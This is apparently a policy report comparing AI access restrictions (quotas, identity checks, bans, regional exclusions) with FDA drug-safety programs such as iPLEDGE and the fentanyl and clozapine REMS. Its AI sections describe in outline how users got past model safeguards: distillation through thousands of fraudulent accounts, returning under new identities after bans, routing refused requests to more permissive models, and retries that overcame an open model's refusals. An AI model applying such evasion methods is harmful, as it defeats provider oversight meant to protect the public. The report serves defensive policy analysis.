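The largest published figures on duplicate accounts concern distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models. Distilling a competitor's model without permission takes so many requests that the copier has to spread them over many accounts.

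In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September it reported a campaign by Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Anthropic had given senators a lower figure for Alibaba in June, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts at 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. The two periods only partly overlap, so the campaign may have grown quickly. Anthropic may also have missed much of it at first.

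The September report allows a rough estimate of how hard each lab used its accounts.

| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 13 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba | Its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 850 |

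A quota of 50 requests a day would frustrate many programmers, yet the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account stayed well below it. Some accounts were probably active for only a few days, so their daily use would have been higher than these averages. Under that quota, Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. That would have been a serious obstacle, but perhaps not enough to stop it, since one network Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

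These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Other American sources describe the same pattern. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Caixin Global (2026), a joint report by the NSA, the FBI and CISA alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

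### Detection and the return after a ban

A single request for careful data analysis can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts indicate a distillation campaign. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

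Patterns across accounts can also expose fraud that a content filter would miss. In April 2026, a studio behind more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. Each exchange read like ordinary companion role play and did not reveal that the app had promised its users human partners. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Under a cap of 50 requests per account per day, the studio would have needed roughly 3,400 accounts to reach that volume.

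Bans often stop users only briefly. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a platform that gave life scientists in excluded countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against them as a group (the approach in the last row of the first table). It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an excluded country, and it bans those that fail. In February it had already strengthened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters exploited most. Targeting these accounts is reasonable, but the programs also serve people who may find extra checks hardest to pass.

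### Resale and excluded regions

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers supply it anyway. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Ant Financial and ByteDance also allegedly gained access, using overseas subsidiaries among other routes. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

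According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did much the same to some of its users, including engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. The threat of a ban can't deter people who don't know they are using Claude.

In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts by excluded users, most of them ordinary civilian science. A regional ban therefore mainly affects harmless work if people obey it. Its safety benefit depends on stopping the few dangerous projects, whose backers may have more money and more reason to get around it.

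### Moving to another model

Restricted users can also switch models. Before releasing its model GLM-5.3, the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards made this so unproductive that Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. The platform for life scientists automated such switches by sending more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

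Restricting a model can still reduce harm when users switch to a weaker one. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher in an excluded region using Claude for work on making bird flu better adapted to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models, Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. It is judging its own safeguards, but the models' limited skill in biology makes the estimate plausible.

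Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control, because someone who runs a downloaded copy faces no quota. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals. On a hosted service, a quota could have slowed those attempts.

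AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding closed models with similar scores and counting the months between release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a model released four months before it.

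Other estimates of how far open models lag cover different skills and periods. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the group's own estimates. The latest, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concerns GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those with private questions.

| Source | Skill | Estimated lag |
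|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

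The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. This may partly explain GLM-5.3's results. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is probably a better guide to GLM-5.3's overall hacking ability.

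A model that far behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How long a restriction buys time

For hacking, these estimates suggest that people can download a model comparable to a restricted leading model after roughly four to seven months. The case of Mythos Preview fits that range. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai also planned a very short access tier, giving selected security partners early access while holding back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself. Simple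 techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the study's simulated tests.

A restriction that a provider adds after release has less time to work before users can switch to a substitute model. If an open-weight equivalent arrives six months after a model's launch and the provider discovers the danger after four, a new restriction has two months to work. A restriction on companion chat may have no time, because role play doesn't require a leading model and suitable alternatives already exist.

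Account fraud may also shorten the lag. If copying Claude helps a lab build a strong open-weight model, weak account checks help create the substitute that later makes the restriction pointless. The American agencies called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Nobody outside those companies can say how much later GLM-5.3 would have arrived without distillation, and CAISI's and AISI's comparisons of finished models can't separate the effects of copying from those of the labs' own research.

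The extra months help least where defenders are slow to update, as hospitals often are. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week.

### Who is still deterred

Critics argue that such restrictions stop honest people but not determined attackers. The reporter Tony Peng makes this argument about a possible US ban on dangerous open-weight models, because anyone abroad could still download them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that most people depend on download sites and cloud companies that US law can reach. He argues that a ban would push the models underground, where ordinary companies and users would be unlikely to seek them out. He compares this with gun control, which he says works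 in many countries although some criminals still get guns.

Unlike a smuggled gun, a single leaked file can supply everyone, so the comparison is imperfect. But MacCarthy is probably right that a small obstacle will stop many ordinary users. The same reasoning supports quotas and account checks. If an identity check raised the cost of a fraudulent account from $2 to $100, the 20 accounts in the earlier example would cost $2,000 instead of $40, which might deter a petty fraudster. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would cost $350,000, which a company that size could easily pay.

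Threat reports cover only the persistent users whom the provider caught, so they can't show how many people gave up at the first obstacle or evaded detection. A provider could learn more by requiring an identity check for a random share of new accounts and comparing how many in each group it later bans for abuse. It would also have to look for people who failed the check and came back through an account that didn't require one.

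The risk of being traced gives cautious users another reason to stop. Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such record with a provider, so restrictions can push dangerous users to where providers can't see them. Anthropic learned of the bird flu project because the researcher was using Claude, and it would probably have learned nothing if the researcher had downloaded a model instead.

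## How drug programs restrict use, and what they have achieved

Restrictions on drugs are harder to evade than restrictions on AI models. A patient has to get a restricted drug through a doctor and a pharmacist, who could each lose their license for breaking the rules, while someone who loses access to an AI model can often open another account or download a substitute. Drug programs should therefore show what conditions of use can achieve when evasion is fairly hard, but their record is weaker than that advantage would suggest.

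### Who designs a program and whom it binds

Congress passed the 2007 REMS law after many users of the painkiller Vioxx died from heart attacks and strokes. According to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the US health department's inspector general, the FDA decides whether a drug needs a program and which components it must have. The manufacturer drafts the program, runs it once the FDA has approved it after discussions, and reports to the FDA on how well it works, normally after 18 months, three years and seven years. The company that earns money from the drug therefore also gathers the evidence on whether the restrictions work, much as AI developers do.

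Between 2008 and 2011 the FDA approved 199 programs, 125 of them for drugs already on the market. Most of the programs (119) consisted only of a leaflet for patients and a timetable for reports, and only 32 included elements to assure safe use, which are binding. The FDA later dropped most of the leaflet-only programs. By May 2023, 59 of the 63 remaining programs had binding elements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023).

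The law lists six such elements, and the FDA can combine them.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribers need training, experience or certification | Doctors take a course before prescribing fast-acting fentanyl |
| Pharmacies or clinics need certification | One central pharmacy mails out the narcolepsy drug sodium oxybate |
| Only certain settings may give the drug | Patients receive natalizumab (Tysabri) at approved infusion centers |
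| The patient must show evidence of safe use | A negative pregnancy test before isotretinoin |
| The patient undergoes monitoring | Monthly pregnancy tests for women of childbearing age on riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs |
| The patient joins a registry | Patients taking the epilepsy drug vigabatrin |

The law also protects patients from excessive restrictions. Each element must address a specific risk named on the drug's label and must not unduly burden access, particularly for people who are seriously ill or have trouble getting care. It should also fit the way pharmacies already work where practical. AI companies choose their conditions of use without any comparable test.

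If a manufacturer breaks the rules of its program, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million in a single proceeding if the violation continues. But the FDA cannot punish a manufacturer for leaving requested information out of a report. Some manufacturers also sent reports late, which the FDA can punish, but by 2013 it had never done so.

### From requirement to outcome

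A requirement can prevent harm only through a chain of steps, any of which can fail. In its 2024 draft guidance, *REMS Logic Model*, the FDA asks manufacturers to plan these steps in advance by linking the program's goal to narrower objectives, the objectives to specific requirements, and the requirements to measurable outcomes.

Bosentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs but can damage the liver, so its program relied on monthly liver tests. A test helps only if the patient has it, the doctor reads the result, and the doctor then lowers the dose or stops the drug before the damage becomes serious. A manufacturer could measure the share of refills that follow a test, the share of abnormal results that lead to a change in treatment, and the number of patients whose livers fail. Near-perfect adherence to testing would show only that patients are having the tests.

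Marc Humbert and colleagues (2007) measured some of the later steps in Europe, where doctors reported on patients through an online surveillance system. Of 4,623 patients new to bosentan, 352 developed raised liver enzymes and 150 stopped the drug for that reason, so the tests did lead to action. But the study had no untested group, so nobody knows how many of the 150 would otherwise have suffered serious liver damage.

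### Isotretinoin and the monthly pregnancy test

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, is a very effective acne drug that causes major birth defects in an estimated 20% to 35% of exposed fetuses. Since 2006, American patients have had to enroll in the iPLEDGE program to get it. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (2006) describes the program's checks. Doctors, pharmacies, wholesalers and all patients, including men, register in one database. Before a woman who could become pregnant gets her first prescription, her doctor enters two negative pregnancy tests and the two forms of contraception she has agreed to use. Every month after that, she takes another test and her doctor counsels her again. She and her doctor also each enter the contraception she is using, and their entries must match. She can get at most a 30-day supply at a time.

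The previous program, called SMART, had similar requirements, but doctors and pharmacists checked the tests by hand. iPLEDGE mainly added a computer that could block the prescription. Comparing the two programs therefore gives an idea of what automating an existing check achieves.

Shin, Cheetham and colleagues made that comparison at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (2011). They followed 8,344 women through 9,912 courses of treatment, covering two years under each program, and found 29 fetal exposures after checking medical charts to confirm pregnancies. The rate fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.69).

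Later reviews disagree about this result. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* (Khiali, Gharekhani and Entezari-Maleki, 2018) reports it as a significant reduction, while *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of no significant reduction. The original study supports the 2025 review, so the 2018 review seems to be mistaken.

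The study was too small to rule out a benefit from iPLEDGE, though. It estimated that the risk under iPLEDGE was 0.76 times the earlier risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61, so the data fit anything from a fall of nearly two thirds to a rise of about 60%. Kaiser had fewer than 10,000 courses in total. If iPLEDGE really cut exposures by a quarter, from 3 per 1,000 courses to 2.25, a study would need about 73,000 courses under each program to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual standard of significance.

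Many pregnancies still happen nationwide. Brzeziński and colleagues cite more than 4,600 reported between 2006 and 2017, or roughly 390 a year. Canada, where the program is voluntary, offers a rough comparison. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarizes a study of 59,271 women who took isotretinoin there, which found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on the definition of pregnancy.

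| Where | Program | Pregnancies per 1,000 | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, 2004–2006 | SMART | 3.1 | Course of treatment |
| Kaiser, 2006–2008 | iPLEDGE | 2.7 | Course of treatment |
| United States, after the first year | iPLEDGE | 3 to 5 | Year |
| Four Canadian provinces | Voluntary | 3.1 to 6.2 | User |
| Estonia, 2017–2020 | European program | 6.6 | Woman treated, including shortly after treatment |

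The figures can't be ranked because their denominators and the countries' contraceptive habits differ too much. Still, if the American database made a very large difference, the Canadian and American figures would probably be much further apart. Every group had some kind of program, so the table can't show how much the counseling they all received helped.

A plausible reason automation added so little is that the database can confirm a recent negative pregnancy test, which keeps a woman who is already pregnant from starting the drug, but not that she uses the contraception she named. The program has to take her word for that, as a chatbot does when a user declares their age. The rules also don't account for large differences between contraceptive methods. An implant or an intrauterine device is more than 99.5% effective alone, but Brzeziński and colleagues point out that iPLEDGE still requires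 a second method.

Stricter supervision can lead patients to stop treatment early. Brzeziński and colleagues studied 569 Polish women under three versions of the European program, and none became pregnant. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, a group that size would be expected to have about 1.7 pregnancies and would have an 18% chance of having none, so the result is weak evidence about safety. But all 27 women who stopped treatment early were in the strictest version, which required a monthly visit to a gynecologist. Closer monitoring may have caught side effects sooner, or the women may have tired of the visits.

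### Fast-acting fentanyl and the missing sanctions

The program for fast-acting fentanyl failed at a different point. The drug comes as sprays, lozenges and tablets absorbed through the mouth or nose, and it is far stronger than morphine. It is for cancer patients whose pain breaks through their regular opioids. Any dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body isn't used to opioids. The program began in March 2012 and required doctors and pharmacists to take a course and enroll. Patients signed an agreement, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies.

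For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents on the program through a freedom of information request. The results after five years appear below in the order of the steps in the FDA's logic model.

| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors enroll | Enrollment records | 8,151 prescribers enrolled |
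| Doctors know the rule | Survey of prescribers | 88% knew not to use the drugs in patients without opioid tolerance |
| Doctors follow the rule | Insurance claims | 34.6% to 55.4% of patients lacked tolerance, depending on the product |
| Patients come to less harm | FDA analysis of adverse events | Abuse rose relative to the number of prescriptions |

Prescribers knew the rules but often did not follow them. For the first three years, the reports relied on surveys, which made the program look successful. The surveys were also weak, because the manufacturers closed each one at roughly 300 replies, when only about 6% of the prescribers contacted had answered. In 2015 the FDA asked for an analysis of insurance claims, and the first one found that 51% of patients lacked tolerance. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) gives 42% for the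 same annual report, which is still terrible for a drug that can kill patients without tolerance.

The manufacturers planned to warn, suspend or remove doctors who broke the rules, and to identify them through sources such as their call center and the program's own database. Through those sources they found no case of a doctor prescribing to a patient without tolerance, and they reported removing nobody, while the claims data pointed to thousands of such patients. The FDA typically took eight to ten months to respond to a report, and often responded by asking for more data.

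An early change to the agreement that doctor and patient signed probably made matters worse. The agreement originally required the doctor to declare, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the program's conditions for patients restricted clinical judgment, the FDA let the manufacturers replace this with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant, which a doctor could truthfully sign for any patient.

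Evidence from Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, is more encouraging. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined 99,601 prescriptions for these drugs from 2010 to 2014. Before the program, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. When the program began, that share fell by 22.5%, to about 23%, and it kept falling.

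Both studies can be right, because a program can reduce dangerous prescribing and still leave far too much of it. The studies also measured tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if opioid use reached the required level over any of several periods, from the last week to the last 90 days. The manufacturers' analysis counted only patients with a sufficient supply in the week immediately before. In addition, Medicare patients differ from those with private insurance.

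In the Medicare data, the paperwork also seems to have deterred appropriate and inappropriate users about equally. Total prescribing initially dropped by 26.7%, with drops of about 27% both for patients with cancer, whom the drugs were meant for, and for patients without it. Under a broader definition of who had cancer, the share of prescribing that went to patients without it did dip at first. From the second year, total prescribing climbed back to nearly its old level, although fewer doctors were writing the prescriptions.

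Much of that recovery coincided with the rise of a spray called Subsys. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its manufacturer marketed it aggressively, perhaps illegally, and guided doctors and patients through the program's requirements. This kind of evasion differs from the earlier cases of fake accounts because a company with a financial interest helped people fill in the program's own forms.

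In 2019 the FDA announced a redesign that would require doctors to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription and every outpatient to join a registry. This is close to what iPLEDGE does with pregnancy tests, and it targets the step that had failed. The Inspector General still worried that the new goals no longer limited the drugs to "appropriate patients", and that doctors might take this as permission to prescribe them for other kinds of pain.

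### Clozapine and the end of a program

Clozapine is the strongest case for a required test, and also the best-known case of a regulator deciding that the requirement was no longer needed. It often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have not, but in a small share of patients it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection, a condition called agranulocytosis. The US approved it in 1989 on the condition that patients had regular blood tests, under a rule known as "no blood, no drug".

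Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) reported on the first five years of the manufacturer's national registry, which covered 99,502 patients. Based on experience before approval, they would have expected 995 cases of agranulocytosis and 149 deaths, but the registry recorded 382 cases and 12 deaths. The expected numbers came from a much smaller group of patients, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. Unlike a pregnancy test or a training course, the blood test measures the danger itself, early enough for the doctor to stop the drug and the patient to recover.

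Patients needed weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the next six, and monthly tests for as long as treatment lasted, or about 39 tests in the first year and 12 in each later year. But most of the danger comes at the start of treatment. Jose Alvir and colleagues (1993) found 73 cases among 11,555 American patients, and 61 of them began within three months. A patient who had taken clozapine safely for ten years still needed a test every month, although the risk had become very small.

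Administrative failures in the program also caused harm. When the manufacturers moved to a new system in November 2021, pharmacists and doctors struggled to get through to it, and patients risked suddenly going without the drug, which can bring back psychosis. The FDA responded by letting pharmacists dispense without the system's authorization. In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program was no longer necessary, and in June 2025 the agency removed it. The label still recommends blood tests, but dispensing no longer depends on them.

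Judging the result will take time. A 2018 review by Nicholas Myles and colleagues estimated that clozapine's effect on white blood cells kills about one in 7,700 patients, so even a doubling would be hard to detect. Comparing deaths before and after June 2025 would also be imprecise, because pharmacists had already been free to dispense without authorization for more than three years. Because untreated schizophrenia can also be fatal, a fair evaluation would count the people who start clozapine now but would not have under the program.

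### What the watchdog and the doctors found

The four drugs may not be typical. In 2013, the HHS Office of Inspector General examined the FDA's reviews of 49 programs to see how many were meeting all their goals.

| Main component | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Communication plan | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
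| Patient leaflet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Only one in 19 programs for the most dangerous drugs met all its goals, which is a poor result. But a program counts as a failure if it missed even one goal, and the most common shortfall was that patients or doctors didn't know enough about the risks, which doesn't mean that patients were harmed. The 17 programs that the FDA could not judge are almost as worrying. Nearly half the manufacturers' reports lacked information that the FDA had requested. Among programs that had been reviewed before, 19 of the 22 problems that reviewers had identified were still there at the next review.

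Some of the failures come from goals that were hard to measure. The program for long-acting opioids, a much larger class of painkillers than fast-acting fentanyl, originally aimed to reduce addiction, overdose and death. The FDA found that it could not attribute any change in those outcomes to the program. In 2018 it changed the goal to educating prescribers through voluntary training, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Progress toward the new goal is easier to assess but is weaker evidence that patients are safer. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* covers 153,385 episodes in which patients used opioids meant only for people with opioid tolerance, including several long-acting ones. More than half the patients had no record of that tolerance.

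Doctors who work under these programs mostly think the programs change little. Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 31 physicians in 2016 and 2017 who prescribed natalizumab, riociguat, sodium oxybate or vigabatrin. Most understood why the programs existed and said they would have taken the same precautions anyway. One said the effect on his willingness to prescribe was "zero percent". Another said natalizumab's program made him document that monitoring had happened, but did not ensure that anyone had done it properly.

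Others saw some value. A riociguat prescriber said that without the monthly reminder, "We probably would be a little slacker than that." Several thought the programs mattered more for doctors who rarely treat the disease. But 28 of the 31 interviewees worked at academic medical centers, where doctors see many such patients, so the sample included few of the people most likely to need a restriction. People also tend to overestimate how careful they would be without supervision.

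Patients bear some of the burden of these programs. Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2022) interviewed 63 patients and caregivers for a companion study, *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*. Of these, 34 described some difficulty getting the drug for reasons unrelated to insurance. Many also found the program reassuring.

### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence

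Most of these evaluations compare the periods before and after a program, and several things besides the program can change between them.

Harm may already be falling when a program starts. Medicare prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl were declining by 1% a month before the program began. At that pace they would be about 11% lower after a year even without the program, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that drop would look like the program's effect. To account for this, Fleischman and colleagues fitted a line to the months before March 2012, extended it, and measured how far the later months departed from it. They also checked the result against prescriptions for all opioids. Their method, called an interrupted time series, removes a steady trend but not the effects of other events around the same time, such as the marketing of Subsys and growing alarm about opioids.

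Data from before a program may also be missing. When the FDA reviewed isotretinoin in December 2011, officials and manufacturers found that they had no data on how people had used the drug before the program. For fentanyl, the FDA did not ask for a comparison of patients' opioid tolerance before and after the program until 2016, more than four years after the program began.

A program can change how much harm people notice. Pregnancies among isotretinoin patients peaked at 0.65% in the first year of iPLEDGE. The program may have started badly, but monthly testing and a central database would also have revealed pregnancies that previously went unreported. An AI provider that adds monitoring along with a restriction could likewise record more misuse because it detects more of it.

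Restrictions also change who uses the product. Suppose 100,000 women take a drug and 4 in 1,000 become pregnant, for a total of 400 pregnancies. If a tedious new program leads a fifth of the women to give up the drug, there will be 320 pregnancies, although the women still taking it are no safer than before. The program has prevented 80 exposures only because 20,000 women went without treatment. Khiali and colleagues cite data showing that isotretinoin prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began, while use of contraceptives rose only briefly. The dermatologist Arielle Nagler argued in an editorial quoted by ConsultantLive that fewer pregnancies need not mean success if people who could become pregnant are struggling to get the drug.

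Starting a program in some regions or clinics before others would give much better evidence, because the places that start later could be used for comparison. Delaying a program is hard to defend when the drug causes birth defects, but an AI provider testing a session cap does not have that reason to avoid a staggered start.

### Matching the parts

Most parts of a drug program have a counterpart among the conditions of use for AI.

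| Drug program | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescriber | Verified user in an access tier | The prescriber decides on behalf of someone else |
| Certified pharmacy | The host's software, which checks each request | The pharmacy is usually independent of the manufacturer |
| Required test | Automated check, such as an age estimate or a filter | A blood count measures the danger, while a filter guesses at it |
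| 30-day supply | Request quota or session cap | A refill can depend on a new test, but a quota simply resets |
| Registry | Account records and logs | A registry can record what happened to the patient |
| Removal from the program | Account ban | A doctor can't easily become a different doctor |

The comparison is closest for access tiers in cybersecurity, and the fentanyl program is a warning for the companies that run them. Its prescribers were certified and mostly knew the rules, but large numbers broke them. The manufacturers knew from certification who the prescribers were, but someone had to look at the prescriptions to learn how they were prescribing the drug.

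AI providers can monitor use more easily than the fentanyl manufacturers could, because every request passes through the host. The manufacturers needed insurance records held by others to discover the problem. A host can also tighten a restriction within hours, whereas the FDA took seven years to announce a serious redesign of the fentanyl program.

In other respects the drug model fits AI badly. A drug has a defined use. Regulators could define opioid tolerance exactly (for example, at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for a week or longer), so analysts could count violations in insurance claims. No similar definition separates a proper request to find flaws in code from an improper one. Doctors also legally prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but even those uses are few compared with the uses of a general-purpose model.

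A drug also reaches the patient through a licensed doctor, who has years of training, a duty to the patient and a career to lose. Someone who asks a chatbot for help usually decides for themselves what they need and then uses it. Companies that vouch for their own security staff play a role closer to the doctor's, but no professional board can bar a dishonest penetration tester from practicing. Companion chatbots have no intermediary unless a parent takes on the role.

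Finally, a drug keeps the same composition. An isotretinoin capsule in 2017 contained the same molecule as one in 2006, so evidence about it could accumulate over a decade. Under the FDA's standard timetable, the first report on a program is due after 18 months. OpenAI changed the name, tiers and main models of its cybersecurity program within ten months. A model would probably be obsolete by the time a study like Kaiser's had finished. AI evaluations would have to be much faster, or measure something that stays the same from one model to the next, such as how many people pass an identity check with false documents.

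### Arguments over an FDA for AI

Proposals to regulate AI like medicine usually focus more on approval before sale than on restrictions afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made a detailed case for FDA-style regulation in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. They want developers to have to show that a model is safe, regulators to see the evidence directly, and oversight to continue after release. Their main reason is that the FDA can demand information that companies would otherwise withhold.

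Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell found several places where the idea fits poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, since a model, an updated version and an application built on it could each count. Some feared harms are too uncertain to design a trial around. Risks can spread beyond the user, and many companies contribute to the final system. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval permanently, and think that better testing methods could remove some of these obstacles.

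The record of REMS is evidence that legal authority isn't enough, because the FDA had that authority over fentanyl and for years lacked either the data or the will to use it. But the skeptics' objection about uncertain harms is weaker for restrictions than for approval. The FDA didn't need to foresee every danger of clozapine to require a blood test for the one it knew about, and an AI regulator could likewise require a safeguard against a specific harm and decide in advance how to measure its success. Defining the product would still be difficult. A manufacturer that alters its molecule has a new drug and needs new approval, while an AI company can change a model's standing instructions in an afternoon, and a regulator would have to decide which of those changes require new tests.

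## Monitoring after release, and when to tighten or lift a restriction

### Why tests miss rare harms

Even if nobody changes a model after release, it can cause harms that its tests missed, because the public uses it far more than its developer tested it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If the developer runs 10,000 test conversations, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply is:

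1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

About nine times out of ten, the developer finds nothing. In a billion conversations, the same chatbot gives a dangerous reply about 10,000 times.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". After 10,000 conversations without a dangerous reply, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a billion conversations could still produce up to about 300,000 dangerous replies.

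Developers need far fewer tests if they know which conversations to test. Suppose the chatbot fails only when users ask about one medicine, which they do in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and it gets 1% of those conversations wrong. The overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000, but 300 test conversations about that medicine would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Targeted tests work well for dangers that someone has thought of, but to find the others, the provider has to monitor the chatbot in use.

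### How the FDA watches a drug after approval

Drug makers have the same problem on a smaller scale. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure is still consistent with a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. The FDA therefore collects evidence after approval through reports of suspected harm, a network of health records, and studies it can require manufacturers to run.

Patients and doctors can report a suspected side effect to the FDA or the manufacturer, but they don't have to. Manufacturers must pass on what they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the drug's label. Analysts then look for harms that turn up unusually often among one drug's reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

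Proportional reporting ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the harm) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. This example easily meets a widely used screening rule that Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001, under which a possible link deserves a closer look if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

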